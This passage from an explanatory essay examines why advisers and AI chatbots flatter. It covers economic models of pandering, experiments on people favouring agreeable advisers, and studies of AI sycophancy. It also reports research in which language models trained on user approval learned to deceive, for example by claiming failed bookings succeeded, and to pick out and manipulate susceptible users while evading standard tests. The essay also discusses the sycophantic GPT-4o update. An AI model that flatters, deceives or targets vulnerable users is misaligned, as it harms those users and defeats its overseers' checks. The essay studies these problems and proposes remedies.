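or a third. The mechanic needed only a tenth, because a client who left cost him nine times what he gained from a successful deception. An informed user's disapproval counts as one rating. Even if every informed user would have approved of the honest answer and none approved of the misleading one, *a* would be only 1, and the threshold would still be 23 percent. An informed user who cancels a subscription costs the company much more than a click, but training on ratings registers only the click. And if informed users enjoy flattery too, no informed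 share is large enough.

### Yes men

Economists first studied this problem in the workplace. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers employees whose pay depends on a superior's opinion of their work. The superior can't directly observe whether a report is right, so she compares it with her own impression.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a manager pays her analyst a bonus if his answer matches hers. Her impression is right 70 percent of the time, and his answer is right 80 percent of the time if he investigates. An honest report then matches her impression 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess, so the bonus gives him a reason to investigate. But if he can predict her impression more than 62 percent of the time, perhaps from a remark she made, he earns more by repeating it back to her, and she learns nothing new about the question.

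The manager could pay the adviser a fixed salary instead. He would then have no reason to agree with her, but no reason to work hard either. In Prendergast's theory, the firm has to trade off effort against honesty.

### Competing for a client who already has an opinion

Prendergast's employee panders because of how his boss pays him. Cummins and Nyman (2002) argue in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure* that competition can lead an adviser to pander even when he and the client want exactly the same thing. In their example, an investment manager must choose between a dot-com and a widget maker. The manager and the client split the return equally, so both want the better investment.

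Everybody knows that the dot-com is more likely to be the better investment, but each manager also has private evidence that is more accurate than this common opinion. A manager with no rivals follows the evidence. When there are two managers and they disagree, the client follows the common opinion and takes her money to the one who recommended the dot-com. A manager whose evidence favours the widget-maker may therefore recommend the dot-com, for fear of losing the client to the other manager.

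Solving the model for managers whose evidence is right 75 percent of the time gives these results:

| Chance that the dot-com is better, before any advice | How often a manager recommends it against the evidence | Client's success with two managers | Client's success with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| 65% | 36% | 71% | 75% |
| 70% | 60% | 72% | 75% |

When the client's own opinion is right 60 percent of the time, competition helps because she gets two honest opinions. Once it is right more than about 64 percent of the time, the managers start catering to it, and she would do better with only one of them. As Cummins and Nyman point out, a better-informed client can therefore get worse advice. The same thing happened to the manager whose own evidence was nearly as good as her analyst's.

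These investment managers at least lose money when the client does. An adviser rewarded only with approval has no such stake, and would have a reason to cater to the client even without a rival.

### Agreement as a sign of expertise

The client in that model reasons correctly, but real clients may take agreement as proof of competence, which would make pandering more profitable. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020), in *The Expert and The Charlatan*, tested this with 272 students, who answered eleven questions about economics and saw the answers of two computerised advisers. One adviser was usually right about 85 percent of the time. The other always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of laypeople, which was correct for six of the eleven questions.

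One question, for example, was about a merit-based scholarship that goes to 5 percent of applicants. If an undergraduate picked at random applies, what is the chance of winning it? The right answer is less than 5 percent, because the other applicants are presumably better than average, but the popular answer is 5 percent.

The students then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them, and most students earned money for each correct answer. Only 15 percent chose the expert. In a second group, which also learned how the charlatan picked his answers, 28 percent chose the expert.

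*'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 600 people in England and Wales, made the task easier. The expert was right on all ten questions and the populist on four. Participants knew this, and knew that the populist gave the most popular answers, but only 32.5 percent chose the expert.

Another group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. Somebody with three right answers must agree with the expert on exactly three, so a participant could usually identify the expert by counting agreements. The share choosing the expert rose to 42 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from random choice. A third group did the same exercise with a stranger's answers, and 34 percent chose the expert. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, since these participants had no answers of their own to defend. Many seem to have simply picked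 whichever adviser agreed more with the answers in front of them.

That rule works well for people who know the subject. It fails here because the researchers picked questions that laypeople often get wrong, and because the advisers gave no reasons and had no credentials. An expert who could explain the scholarship answer would probably have persuaded more people.

### How much AI models flatter

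In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Early studies mostly tested whether a model would accept a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined whether models endorse what users have done. A model can flatter users this way while disagreeing with them, as when a user confesses to having done something wrong and it replies, "You did what's right for you."

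Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature. Another language model classified the replies, and these percentages exclude replies that took no clear position. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

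Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read one reply, which either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. The table compares participants who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

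| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Three-quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received flattery.

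The flattered participants nevertheless rated the answers 9 to 15 percent higher, trusted the model more and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return. Rewarding an adviser for ratings or return visits would therefore favour the answers that made people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether personal traits, including personality and attitudes to AI, changed this preference, and found none that did so significantly. Informed users whose disapproval could discipline a sycophantic model may exist, but the traits measured did not identify them.

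One reason may be that the flattery is hard to spot. Stanford University (2026), where several of the researchers work, reports that the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. When a user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model replied that the deception seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. In the second experiment, flattery affected participants more if they thought its source was objective.

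Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warmer or more machine-like style made no difference to their judgements either.

### Compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the psychologist Ben Tappin objects that these experiments don't show whether people are worse off for using a chatbot, because that depends on what they would otherwise have done. Many would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might have taken their side even more readily than the chatbot did. The people in the comparison were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one experiment, the researchers had also instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which most people's friends wouldn't do.

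Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questioned the method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, but agreed that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences. Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen outsiders for the comparison because many users think of AI as an outsider. They agreed that it is an open question whether friends would flatter more or less than the models.

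Tappin's objection is a good one against the claim that sycophantic AI harms society overall. It is weaker against the claim about incentives, because a developer choosing between two versions of a model compares them with each other, not with the user's friends. But the critical chatbot is a problem for the incentives claim too, because participants may have disliked its condemnation rather than its honesty. They might have approved of a tactful, honest answer nearly as much as flattery. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as support.

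### Learning whom to manipulate

A model trained for approval can flatter some users and not others. Suppose only 2 users in 100 are susceptible to manipulation and, as before, manipulation gains 0.3 thumbs-up from each of them and loses 0.6 from each of the others. Manipulating all 100 would gain 0.6 thumbs-up from the two and lose nearly 59 from the rest, so the 98 protect the 2 as long as the model treats everybody alike. Manipulating only the two gains the 0.6 and loses nothing. For selective manipulation to gain approval overall, at least two-thirds of the users the model picks out must be susceptible, which means it has to judge users correctly about 99 percent of the time. A mechanic who hears a few questions could hardly be that accurate, but a chatbot may have hours of conversation to go on.

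In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to win approval by manipulation and deceit, for example by telling a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

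The models learned to do this without being instructed to. When they happened to try it with susceptible users, it earned approval, and training made it more common with users who gave the same signs. The assistants that offered wealthy users more expensive flights had also learned to treat people differently, but for these models the training signal itself rewarded the difference.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training and using another language model to filter out problematic conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but sometimes the manipulation only became subtler. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem, as one would expect if the tests don't resemble conversations with susceptible users.

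Language models played the users in this study, and those in the susceptible group were designed to reward manipulation. Real people are less consistent, and the trained models were small by current standards. The study shows that training on user approval can lead a model to target susceptible people, but it does not establish how often this happens in commercial products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

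Users' approval caused trouble for OpenAI after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and encouraging reckless decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well in automated tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called a mistake.

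The expert testers were informed principals, but OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than data from everyone else. The users who posted the examples were also informed, and they succeeded because they had an audience. Like the nudniks who complain about hotels, they could harm the company far more than a few bad ratings could. Because the company ran one model for everybody, its correction helped users who had enjoyed the flattery as well as those who had objected.

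But this flattery was crude enough to be funny. The models in the *Science* study phrased their flattery in measured, academic language, which people are less likely to screenshot and share.

### Advertising in chat assistants

Advertising adds a reward that doesn't depend on the user's approval. A sponsor may pay the developer when a user sees a product, clicks on it or buys it, so the developer can profit from a bad recommendation as directly as a salesman on commission can.

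In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. If it keeps that promise, a user can ignore the advertisements and still get the same advice. But even separate advertisements earn more when users come back and spend more time with the chatbot, which gives the company another reason to please them.

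Advertisements inside the answers would be harder to resist. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked product promotions into their replies. Participants had difficulty noticing the promotions and rated the replies higher when the promotions weren't labelled as advertising. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. So some users would have disapproved, but they didn't know the replies contained advertising.

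Labels supply that fact, but knowing about the bank's interest didn't protect the investors its chatbot advised. Outsiders could better check OpenAI's promise by asking versions of ChatGPT with and without advertising the same questions and comparing their recommendations.

### Giving informed judgements more weight

Developers can change how much each judgement counts. If training counts an informed judgement *w* times, the threshold becomes

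*b* / (*b* + *wa*).

In the example at the start of this section, counting each informed judgement ten times lowers the threshold from a third to about 5 percent. The developer has to know whose judgements are informed, which is easiest if it pays experts and gives them time to check the answers. For example, a doctor can recognise a dangerous prescription that a grateful patient would have rewarded.

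Expert raters don't solve the problem of targeting if they rate only their own conversations, because a model that has learned to identify susceptible users will not classify a doctor as one. The experts would have to judge what the model told susceptible users, either by reading those users' conversations, which would intrude on their privacy, or by imitating such users well enough for the model to classify the experts as susceptible.

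Another approach is to ask the same users later, when they know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of a chatbot's shopping advice and showed them to raters before asking for a judgement. Models trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers at the expense of their needs. Models trained on ratings given with hindsight served those needs better, and an experiment with human participants supported this. The method depends on an accurate simulation, though, and the consequences of shopping advice are easier to simulate than those of medical advice.

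The experiments with the expert and the charlatan suggest that seeing outcomes improves people's judgement only slowly. After choosing an adviser, the students in the first study went through the questions again, saw the correct answer each time and could switch advisers at any point. By the last question, 46 percent of the first group and 52 percent of the second had the expert, up from 15 and 28 percent. Students who weighed the evidence correctly would have chosen the expert in 70 to 75 percent of cases. The students behaved roughly as if their first adviser had started with an extra 0.6 of a correct answer, and a few stayed with the charlatan to the end. A developer who can score advice against outcomes should therefore do so rather than show users the outcomes and ask what they think.

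Many questions have no such score. A user who never apologised to a friend won't find out whether an apology would have saved the friendship, so advice about quarrels remains a credence good however long the developer waits. For these cases, Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to measure sycophancy before releasing a model. They doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it.

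Reducing sycophancy doesn't appear to be technically difficult. Stanford University reports that the researchers could modify models to be less sycophantic, and that just telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. But a more critical model might lose ratings and return visits, and a developer is more likely to accept that loss if its competitors have to accept it too.
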